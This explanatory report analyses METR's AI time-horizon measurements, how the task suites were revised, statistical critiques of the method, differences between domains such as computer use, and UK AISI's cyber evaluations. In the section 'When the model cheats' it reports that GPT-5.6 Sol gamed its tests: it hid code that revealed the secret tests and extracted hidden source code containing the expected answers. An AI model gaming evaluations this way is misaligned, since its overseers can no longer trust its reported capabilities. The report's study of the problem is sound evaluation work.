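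| Model | TH1 (minutes) | TH1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most of the new values were inside the old confidence intervals. The interval for Opus 4.5 narrowed, with its upper end falling from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But the estimates fell for old models and rose for recent ones, which makes progress look faster.

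| Models released since | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Growth per year, TH1 → TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× → 3.6× |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6× → 6.9× |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10× → 17× |

(For the period since 2019, METR combined the new values with the TH1 values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which it had not measured again.)

The long-run trend is robust because it spans seconds to hours, so moving a few models by 50% barely changes its slope. The recent trend is much less robust. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for choosing them. Extrapolations from the last row of the table therefore partly reflect METR's choice of tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January update, estimates growth of about tenfold a year, up from about threefold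 before 2024. It predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing.

Changing the software had a smaller effect. On the old tasks, o3's horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes under Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Both changes were well within the intervals, but o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly higher with the old software when METR compared the old and new software task by task.

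On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the regularisation of its fits, and the correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. Regularisation is a penalty that discourages extreme values, such as a very steep slope, when there are few data. Too strong a penalty makes the curve too flat, which matters most for the strongest models. If a model passes 75% of four-hour tasks, a curve with a slope of 0.7 reaches 50% at about 12 hours, while one with a slope of 0.5 reaches it at about 18 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's chart gave about 12 hours after the correction. METR's Joel Becker recalled an estimate of 14.5 hours in an interview with Lee, which was probably the figure from before the correction.

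### When the model cheats

METR (2026) began measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the TH1.1 suite before the model's release in June 2026. It detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on its standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

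The model's time horizon is 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats these runs. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, a 24-fold increase takes about a year and a half.

None of the ways to score a cheating run is clearly right. Counting it as a failure makes the time horizon too short whenever the model could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the run out gives a result in between, but this is neutral only if the model cheats as often on tasks it can solve as on tasks it can't. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, leaving out those runs removes mostly failures from the record. Counting cheating as failure seems most useful for someone who wants to know whether the agent will do the job as asked, and less useful for someone who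 wants an upper bound on what the model can do. METR adds that the prompts in the scaffold can also influence how often a model cheats, so the rate is not a fixed property of the model.

### Running out of hard tasks

An ordinary benchmark saturates when scores bunch up near the maximum. Lee's example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many subjects, where leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so there is little room for higher scores. A time horizon has no maximum, but its measurement saturates when a model passes most of the longest tasks. There are then too few failures to show where the curve should come down, so the estimate depends on a few tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve.

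Claude Opus 4.6 was already close to this point. Its estimated time horizon was 14.5 hours, with a confidence interval from about 5 to 66 hours. Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be under about 15. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March, Cotra doesn't take that number literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and many of their human times are guesses. She still concludes that her forecast was much too conservative. This is reasonable with ten months left in the year, although the estimate is very uncertain. The lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, is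 below GPT-5.2's previous record, which Lee puts at half the new estimate, or about six hours.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of "at least 16 hours", and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. The figure is a lower bound and the true value might be 17 hours or 100, so it can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down. It is also easy to misread. The newsletter post *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the model as completing some tasks that take skilled people about 16 hours, which is a much weaker claim than completing half of them.

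Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. METR pays its baseliners at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs for a month to do it. METR also can't build a long task by joining short ones. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. In its September 2026 pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used only five tasks to test the model's capabilities. One was a constrained version of NanoGPT Speedrun, a popular AI research competition.

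On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published a new version of the chart, TH2, with tasks that take people far longer than those in TH1.1. Strong models fail some of these longer tasks, so METR can again put an upper limit on their horizons. The reported doubling time, which is unconfirmed, is 3.6 months (about 110 days), or tenfold growth a year. If correct, this is somewhat slower than the 89 days that TH1.1 gave for models since 2024. Newsroom America's summary says the doubling time on the original chart was four months, but METR's first result, in March 2025, was about seven months. Four months is closer to the pace of more recent models.

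Adding longer tasks to the suite does not by itself make the scale more trustworthy, because METR has to find out how long those tasks take people and assume that, at those lengths, tasks that take people longer are still harder for AI.

### Where human time stops predicting difficulty

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's public data, with 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the formula's straight line with a flexible curve whose slope could vary but which never fell. All the models shared this curve, so it describes the tasks rather than any one model.

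The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

To test the new fits on unseen tasks, they split the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curve on four and predicted the results in the fifth, repeating this for each group. They scored the predictions on 12 measures of accuracy (four scoring rules, each with three ways to weight the tasks), and their point estimates beat a strong version of METR's method on all 12. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For some of these models, the new horizon was outside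 METR's 95% confidence interval.

Nguyen and Fithian also fitted a version based on item response theory, which estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together. The rescaled abilities, when plotted, were almost identical to METR's chart, and closer to it than their own corrected time horizons were. METR's method may therefore measure ability quite well but attach the wrong number of minutes to it. If so, the chart is useful for following progress but could mislead anyone who wants to know what a model with a ten-minute horizon can do. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

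Nguyen and Fithian found no flat stretch among the longer tasks, but they warn that a flat or steep one could appear as suites add tasks longer than 30 hours. If tasks of 30 to 300 hours turned out to be about equally hard for AI, a model that could do the shortest of them would need only a modest gain in ability to do nearly all of them, and its horizon would rise sharply, which a straight-line fit wouldn't reveal.

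### Errors in the human times

Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of the tasks in TH1.1, or about 66, as having an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a task can also count as measured based on a single successful attempt. The paper's analysis covers only the 96 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks whose times come from people who did them.

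Random errors in the human times flatten the fitted curve. Some tasks rated at an hour really take 15 minutes and others four hours, so passes on easy tasks and failures on hard ones are recorded at the same task length. Suppose a model's true slope is 0.6, its 50% horizon is 60 minutes, the tasks are spread evenly over all lengths, and the ratings are typically wrong by a factor of four in either direction. The fitted 50% horizon would still be about 60 minutes, because the errors roughly cancel out there. But the slope would fall to about 0.5, and the 80% horizon would fall from 12 minutes to about 8. Random errors in human times therefore distort estimates of a model's reliability more than they distort the headline 50% horizon.

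*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a check on errors in the human times, which a researcher named Barry ran for METR using simulation-extrapolation. This method adds noise to the human times in steps, records how the estimate changes at each step, and extends that pattern backwards to estimate the result with perfect measurements. It requires a realistic guess at the size of the errors, and there is little to base that guess on for long tasks that nobody has timed.

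Even if the human times were perfect, two tasks that take people equally long could differ greatly in difficulty for AI. Zhao reports that Moss, in a reanalysis, gave each task its own random deviation in difficulty and separated the success rate on a typical task of a given length from the average rate over all tasks of that length. The 80% horizon differs by about a factor of ten between the two rates. The average applies when someone gives an agent a random task from the suite. A manager who already knows that a task is typical can expect a much better chance of success at lengths well below the 50% horizon.

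### A constant rate of failure

METR chose the logistic curve because it fits, not because a theory of agents predicts it. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler rule, that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. A long task is then just more minutes in which something can go wrong, and every agent has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. If the half-life is h, the success rate on a task of length t is

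2^(−t / h)

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) observes that METR's curve is more flexible than this kind of exponential decay but requires estimating one more number, the slope, for each model. The two rules can agree at 50% and still differ a lot at other success rates, as they do for a model with a one-hour horizon.

| Human time for the task | METR's curve, β = 0.6 | Constant failure rate |
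|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% | 84% |
| 30 minutes | 65% | 71% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% | 25% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 6% |
| 8 hours | 14% | 0.4% |

With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon is always about 32% of the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 would then have had an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes on the old suite, but METR's fit gave 27. Ord himself gave up the constant-rate hypothesis in 2026. According to Zhao, he concluded that agents' failure rates fall as a task goes on. Another analysis, by Hamilton, also suggested a decline and found it even stronger for people than for leading models. If that is right, an agent that has completed the first hour of a task without failing is less likely to fail in the second hour than it was in the first.

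Zhao argues that the curve can't support this conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose the failure rate is constant within every task, but half the tasks have a half-life of 15 minutes and the other half have one of 4 hours. The agent passes 45% of one-hour tasks and 36% of two-hour tasks. Someone who treated this as a single process would infer a 55% chance of failure in the first hour and only 21% in the second. But no rate has changed, and the apparent drop occurs because almost all the longer tasks that the agent still passes are of the easy kind. Zhao shows that constant rates within tasks can account for any curve of METR's type with an 80% horizon of at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, which includes the one for Opus 4.5. A rising failure rate within tasks can also produce the same curve.

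Repeated runs can help separate these cases. If the failure rate is constant, an agent should pass a one-hour task twice in two runs as often as it passes a two-hour task of the same kind in one run, because it has as many chances to fail. If failures mostly happen early, it should pass both short runs less often than the long one, because it has to get through the risky early period twice. If failures mostly happen late, it should pass both short runs more often than the long one.

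Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs at a task in METR's data had the same result in 83% of cases, whereas METR's type of statistical model, which treats runs as independent, predicted about 60%. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row. On average, this length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, whereas a constant failure rate would make it four times shorter. In Zhao's own analysis of the TH1 data, the results for all five leading models suggested that the failure rate rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's revised view. On TH1.1, whether it rises depends on how METR obtained the human times.

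Zhao's test needs strong assumptions. Runs that METR launches together may fail for a shared reason, such as an infrastructure fault, which would look like a rising failure rate. Zhao therefore compares runs from different batches. The test also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is like a whole one-hour task, which METR's data can't confirm because each task has only one length. The agreement between runs might mean only that human time is a loose guide to difficulty, so that a model reliably solves some one-hour tasks and can't solve others. To find out, researchers would have to give agents the same task at several lengths, such as repairing a program with two, four or eight linked faults.

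## How far time horizons differ between domains

A model with a time horizon of several hours on METR's mostly software-based tasks might have a horizon of hours, minutes or seconds in other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) was the first systematic comparison. It used nine existing benchmarks, in fields from contest mathematics to video, that had public scores for many leading models and some evidence of how long the tasks take people. The time horizons were calculated from the published scores, with almost no new model runs.

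### Working back from published scores

Most benchmarks publish only an overall percentage, not the result of every run. Where the researchers could get scores for individual tasks, or for easy, medium and hard groups, they estimated both the horizon and the slope, β. Where they had only an overall score, they assumed a β of 0.6, roughly the average on METR's own suite, and found the horizon at which the formula predicts the model's actual score. On METR's suite, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of those from the full method, and usually within 25%.

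The shortcut works less well when the horizon is far from the lengths of the tasks. On a benchmark with equal numbers of tasks that take people 1, 4 and 16 minutes, a model that scores 90% would have a horizon of about 77 minutes if the slope β is 0.6, but about 29 minutes if it is 1.2. Both figures are extrapolations, since no task takes longer than 16 minutes, and the right slope can't be determined from the score alone. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, the shortcut gave OpenAI's o4-mini a much longer horizon than the finer data supported, because the true slope is much steeper than 0.6.

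Multiple-choice tests needed a correction for guessing. METR added the chance of a lucky answer, c, to the formula. In the standard form of this correction,

success rate = c + (1 − c) × p

where p is the success probability from the usual curve. The value of c is zero for free answers and 1/n for questions with n options. For AIME, an American mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, it is 1/1000. With four options, a model therefore scores 62.5% on questions at its 50% horizon. Without the correction, a model that knew nothing would still get a quarter of the hardest questions right, and its horizon would come out too long.

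A second correction accounts for people's failed attempts. In OSWorld, a test of ordinary desktop software, people completed about 72% of the tasks, so METR divided their times by that rate, which raises the time for each task by about 38%. The adjusted figure is the total time people would spend if they tried the task one after another until someone succeeded. METR didn't adjust its own suite this way, and warns that its software horizons may therefore look too short compared with the others.

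The human times are the weakest part of the study.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | Time annotations from two experts per question |
| MATH | Contest mathematics | Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself on 28 questions |
| Mock AIME | Harder contest mathematics | A rule for dividing the 180-minute exam among 15 questions |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contests | Kwa's approximate times from practising for job interviews |
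| OSWorld | Desktop software | Length of human demonstrations |
| WebArena | Websites | Recorded human sessions |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video |

For LiveCodeBench, Kwa estimated that easy, medium and hard problems take 8, 20 and 40 minutes. Someone else's estimates could easily differ by a factor of two, which is enough to change whether models look better at mathematics or at programming. But errors of that size could not explain the 50-fold gap the study found between domains.

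### Hours in some domains, minutes in others

The best models had 50% horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in science questions, contest mathematics and software, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. METR's suite was in the middle of the group, with a horizon of about 100 minutes and a doubling time of about four months, so its fast growth was not unique to its tasks. But in all these domains, the answer is text or code that a program can usually check.

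In visual computer use, where the agent operates software much as a person does, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than in the leading group. A 100-minute horizon in the leading group corresponds to 1 to 2.5 minutes in computer use. Horizons were growing at a similar rate, and METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind. That estimate is consistent with the size of the gap, since a factor of 50 is between five and six doublings, which take just under two years at four months each.

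The agents' inaccurate clicking may explain some of the gap, but METR doubted that it explained all of it. The OSWorld paper examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them, often after a sound and detailed plan. If clicking were the whole problem, a better pointing tool would remove most of the gap. But agents also did badly on WebArena, where they can read the structure of a web page instead of aiming at a spot on a picture.

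Progress was much slower in driving, where the 50% horizon of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software was doubling about every 20 months. METR treated an hour of driving without a disengagement, in which the system stops driving and the human takes over, as success at an hour-long task. It took the average distance between disengagements from a public tracking website and converted it to time, assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If disengagements come at a constant rate, the 50% horizon is the average time between them multiplied by ln 2, or about 0.69, so a car that averages 100 minutes between disengagements would have a horizon of 69 minutes.

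The driving result is for Tesla's system, not self-driving in general. Drivers may use the system only where they expect it to cope, which would make the estimated time horizon too long. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the data needed to check.

Video questions gave no usable time horizon. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is implausible as a measure of how much work the model can do. METR suspects that a question about a long video doesn't take more steps to answer than a question about a short one. A person can also skip to the relevant part of a video, so video length is a poor measure of human effort too.

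To see whether irrelevant footage was hiding a real effect, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from another benchmark, CG-Bench, which marks the segments that matter for each answer. Each doubling in the length of those segments lowered the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, and the confidence interval included zero. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if the slope, β, was below 0.25 for more than half of the models. At a slope of 0.25, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28, compared with 1.82 at a slope of 0.6.

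The time a task takes people can also stop predicting its difficulty for models as they improve. On GPQA Diamond, the relationship seemed strong for GPT-4 Turbo but weak for the much better Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did nearly as well on questions that take people a long time as on quicker ones. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. Measuring a horizon in minutes or dollars therefore requires evidence in each domain that longer or higher-paying tasks are harder for models.

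METR expects horizons over all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. Its benchmarks probably understate the spread, because people build benchmarks out of tasks that are cheap to run and score, and may favour fields where they expect progress soon. The data include hardly any of the key skills of management or nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States. METR still thought that horizons of days or weeks were possible within five years, even in domains where models could replace people for only seconds or minutes at the time.

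### Computer use in 2026

That forecast has held up well on OSWorld's original tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results for a revised version of the benchmark, listed the best agent at 90.2% in August 2026 and Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%. But a typical task takes a person only about two minutes, so these scores aren't evidence that an agent can do an hour of office work.

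XLANG Lab, which maintains the benchmark, published a test with much longer tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the reimbursement rules, finding the receipts in an email account and matching them to bank charges. It also has to recover personal details from an earlier report, react to an email that arrives while it works, and ask the user about an inconsistency. XLANG Lab wanted the length to come from steps that depend on each other, so it rejected tasks that merely repeated a step or strung unrelated steps together.

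Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and agents receive two very different scores. The full completion score is the share of tasks on which the agent passes every checkpoint, and Epoch AI uses it in its chart of the results. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint the agent passes.

| Agent | Full completion | Partial score | Source and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | XLANG Lab |
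| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | XLANG Lab |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | XLANG Lab |
| Simular Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% | Developer's own test |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Developer's own test, with modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | 65.7% | Developer's own test, on a subset of tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6% | Developer's own test, on a subset of tasks |

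The figures for Simular Sai and Claude Fable 5.1 come from a list kept by Steel.dev, and those for the two newest GPT models come from OpenAI. Fable 5.1's full-completion rate is about twice that of Opus 4.8, but Anthropic's changes to the tasks and grading may account for some of the difference. Comparing Astra's 72.6% with Opus 4.8's 20.6% would be more misleading, because only the second figure counts finished tasks. Comparing two partial scores can also mislead. Fable 5.1 leads Sai by 5 points on partial credit but by 13 points on full completion.

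An agent's partial score can be much higher than its completion rate because finishing a task requires passing every checkpoint. An agent that independently passed each of 27 checkpoints 95% of the time would have a partial score of 95% but finish only 25% of its tasks. If it passed each one 55% of the time, it would almost never finish. Opus 4.8 has a partial score of about 55% and finishes a fifth of its tasks, so the checkpoints it passes must be concentrated in some tasks. On the tasks it doesn't finish, it still earns about 43% of the credit on average. The value of this partial work depends on the task. A half-edited video may save someone time, but an expense claim with the wrong amount could be worse than none.

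Models fully complete far fewer tasks as the tasks get longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finish 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. No model that XLANG Lab plotted exceeds 10% on tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, and none finishes any longer task. Since success rates are far below 50% even in the shortest group, the benchmark can't directly measure a 50% horizon for these models, but METR's shortcut gives a rough estimate. If a typical task in the shortest group takes 30 minutes and β is 0.6, a success rate of 22% implies a horizon of about 7 minutes. That is about a hundredth of the 12 hours that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 on its own tasks. By this rough measure, the gap between software and computer use was about as wide in mid-2026 as METR had found a year earlier.

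The value of β is doubtful here, because the time a task takes people only loosely predicts how hard it is for agents. *OSWorld 2.0*, from XLANG Lab, compares the two. Of the tasks that took people less than 30 minutes, only 11% were easy for agents (an average partial score above 70%), and 44% were hard (an average below 30%). The two measures agreed better on long tasks, as 76% of those that took people more than two hours were also hard for agents. The paper concludes that time-horizon trends from software carry over only partly to computer use.

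Their example of an easy task that agents fail is closing an advertisement that drifts across the screen on a booking website. A person does this without thinking. The agent takes a screenshot, works out where the close button is and clicks there, but by then the button has moved, so more time or a longer plan would not help.

Agents fail the new tasks mostly because they forget a constraint from the instructions, miss a message that arrives partway through, guess when they should ask the user, or submit work without checking it. Few of the failures come from trouble with clicking. Agents spend less than 7% of their effort on correcting mistakes. These problems may get worse on longer tasks, since the agent has more to remember and more chances to build on an early mistake.

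Agents also often bypass the visible interface. GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to writing code, calling APIs and editing files directly, whereas Opus 4.7 split its effort about evenly between these methods and the visible interface. This makes computer use hard to separate from software engineering, because a model can improve at it just by becoming a better programmer. Bypassing the interface doesn't always work, however. In a purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the file behind a spreadsheet and overwrote a protected row, while Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval from a colleague.

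The two models' partial scores also differ within computer use. GPT-5.5 did better on tasks that need visual precision (51.2 to 43.9), and Opus 4.7 did better on tasks that require knowing when to ask the user something (52.0 to 43.1). The second difference is weak evidence because it comes from only six tasks. Still, a capability profile could easily split computer use into two or three rows.

### What a pooled horizon would mean

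A suite that mixed software tasks with office tasks would still yield a single time horizon. Consider a model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours in software and 6 minutes in computer use, with a β of 0.6 in both, on a suite that gives the two domains equal weight at every task length. The pooled success rate is 50% at the geometric mean of the two horizons:

√(480 × 6) ≈ 54 minutes

A 54-minute task is 3.16 doublings below the 8-hour time horizon for software and 3.16 doublings above the 6-minute horizon for computer use. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling, the log-odds of success on the software task are 0.6 × 3.16 ≈ 1.90. The odds are therefore e^1.90, or about 6.7 to 1, which is a success rate of 87%. For a computer-use task of the same length, the odds are reversed and the success rate is 13%.

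| Human time for the task | Software | Computer use | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 98% | 50% | 74% |
| 15 minutes | 95% | 31% | 63% |
| 54 minutes | 87% | 13% | 50% |
| 3 hours 12 minutes | 69% | 5% | 37% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 2% | 26% |

The estimate that the model has a 50% chance of completing a 54-minute task applies only when the task's domain is unknown. A software team that relied on this pooled figure would underestimate the model's time horizon by a factor of about nine, and an office manager would overestimate it by about the same factor.

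Pooling distorts estimates of reliability even more. The model's 80% horizon is about 97 minutes in software and a little over one minute in computer use. The pooled 80% horizon is about three and a half minutes, and on tasks of that length the model succeeds 99% of the time in software and 61% in computer use. Nearly all the failures at that length are in computer use, so further progress in software would hardly change the pooled horizon.

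The pooled 50% horizon also depends on the mix of tasks. For the same model, it would rise from 54 minutes to about 4.6 hours if software had 80% of the weight instead of half, and fall to about 10 minutes if computer use had 80%.

A pooled trend can also hide a domain that has stopped improving. If software and computer use have equal weights and computer use does not improve, the pooled horizon grows by the square root of the growth in software. If the software horizon doubled every four months, the pooled horizon would double every eight, and a chart of it would show steady exponential growth. Someone who saw only that chart might expect office work to follow within a few years, although the data would not support this.

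### UK AISI's measurements in security

Outside general software, the most detailed horizon estimates are for security. The UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimates how long a task in its "narrow" suite can be before a model's success rate falls below 80%. In these tasks, the agent has to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. The task lengths are experts' measured times for more than a third of the tasks and experts' estimates for the rest.

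Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon in security was 16 minutes. METR usually quotes the 50% horizon, which is about five times longer when β is 0.6. On that assumption, Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon in security would be about 80 minutes, compared with the 122 to 164 minutes METR measured on its original suite. The two domains are therefore fairly close, unlike software and computer use. Part of the remaining difference may come from AISI's budget of only 2.5 million tokens per task.

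In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or about 2.8-fold growth a year. In February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which it tested later, were both well above either trend. AISI doesn't know whether they are two exceptional models or the start of a faster trend.

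Leaving out any one model changes the estimate of 4.7 months only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But the estimate does depend on a small number of long tasks. Only six take people eight hours or more, and few people have attempted them under timed conditions. Mythos Preview passed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Both models therefore nearly saturate the suite, and the upper ends of their error bars are very high.

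Without the token limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. But the limit also changes what the horizon measures, because a model that needs 5 million tokens for a task fails it even if it would always succeed with a bigger budget. Some of the growth in AISI's chart may therefore come from models doing the same work with fewer tokens. That matters to anyone paying for the tokens, but less to someone worried about a determined, well-funded attacker.

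AISI's simulated networks test longer operations. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates it would take people 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

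As with OSWorld 2.0, average progress (22 of 32 steps, or 69%) looks better than the completion rate (30%). Even to finish the whole chain 30% of the time, an agent would need just over a 96% chance of passing each step. For an attacker, though, partial progress may be enough, since some of the earlier steps could give access to valuable data.

A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The newer version also completed 3 of 10 attempts at a second network, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before. With ten attempts each, the difference between 3 and 6 could be partly luck, but the first success on Cooling Tower suggests that the newer version was better.

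The agent starts with access to these networks, and nobody defends them. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but can't say whether it could break into well-defended ones. However, the agents were still improving when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so a larger budget would probably have improved the results.

In July 2026 AISI compared these closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as good as Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks but only as good as the older Opus 4.5 on the simulated networks. It therefore trailed the leading models by about four months on short tasks and seven on long operations, a difference that a single security score would not show.

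### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump in everything?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the size of its lead over earlier models depends on the measure.

| Measure | Result | Compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's security horizon (80%) | Passed all six tasks of eight hours or more | Well above both of AISI's trends |
| Epoch AI's security index | About 7 months ahead | Above trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months |
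| METR's time horizon (50%) | At least 16 hours | Unclear |
| Epoch AI's general index | No official score when the debate began | Disputed |

The security index comes from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one score and found that GPT-5.5 was only two to three months ahead of trend. Early comparisons had put GPT-5.5 level with Mythos Preview because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. Several of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so neither model could score much higher than the other.

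Even within security, the jump was uneven. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a known weakness, and Epoch AI thinks the improvement there was clearly large. It is less sure that the improvement in finding weaknesses was as large. The 21 organisations it tracked published serious vulnerabilities at a rate 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026, and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in computing credits to partners who used Mythos Preview to secure their software, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spent on running them. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

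We can't tell from METR's lower bound whether there was a wider jump. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on The Decoder's coverage, reports a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours and that only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. A model exactly on trend would also fall in this range, because two months of growth from Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours, at a doubling time of four months, gives about 17 hours. METR also tested the early version, so its figure may be too low for the model that impressed AISI.

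AISI also calculated how quickly METR's 80% horizons had doubled since late 2024. The doubling time was 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with it, a much smaller departure from the trend than in AISI's own security suite. This is some evidence that the jump was larger in security than in software, although a single new model can't change a long trend by much.

Marcus thinks people read far too much into METR's result. He considers Mythos Preview very good at coding compared with earlier models, and thinks its methods probably work best in areas such as coding and mathematics, where software can formally check the answers. He cites a chart by Ramez Naam that shows the model close to trend on Epoch's general index. He guessed that it would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, a test of how many online jobs an AI system can do.

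The opposing reading is based on Anthropic's own version of the index, which adds the company's internal benchmarks. The writer Benjamin Todd notes that on this version Mythos Preview represents about six months of progress in 2.2 months. A jump that large would be hard to explain if the model had improved only in security, since the index covers many kinds of test. But outsiders can't see how many of the internal benchmarks test coding or security, so they can't tell how broad the gain was.

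Both readings are based on the same data. A comment on Todd's post points out that Naam had no separate measurements and had converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale so that he could compare Mythos Preview with models from OpenAI and Google. Both readings could be right if Anthropic's earlier models were somewhat behind the best of their rivals on the general index. Mythos Preview would then be a big step for Anthropic but a normal one for the industry, whose best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

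Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was announced nine days after Mythos Preview and was within about one point of the company's older trend, whereas Mythos Preview had been 5.8 points above it. This is evidence against the idea that all of Anthropic's models had suddenly begun to improve faster. It doesn't show that the jump wasn't real, because Opus 4.7 was a less capable model than Mythos Preview.

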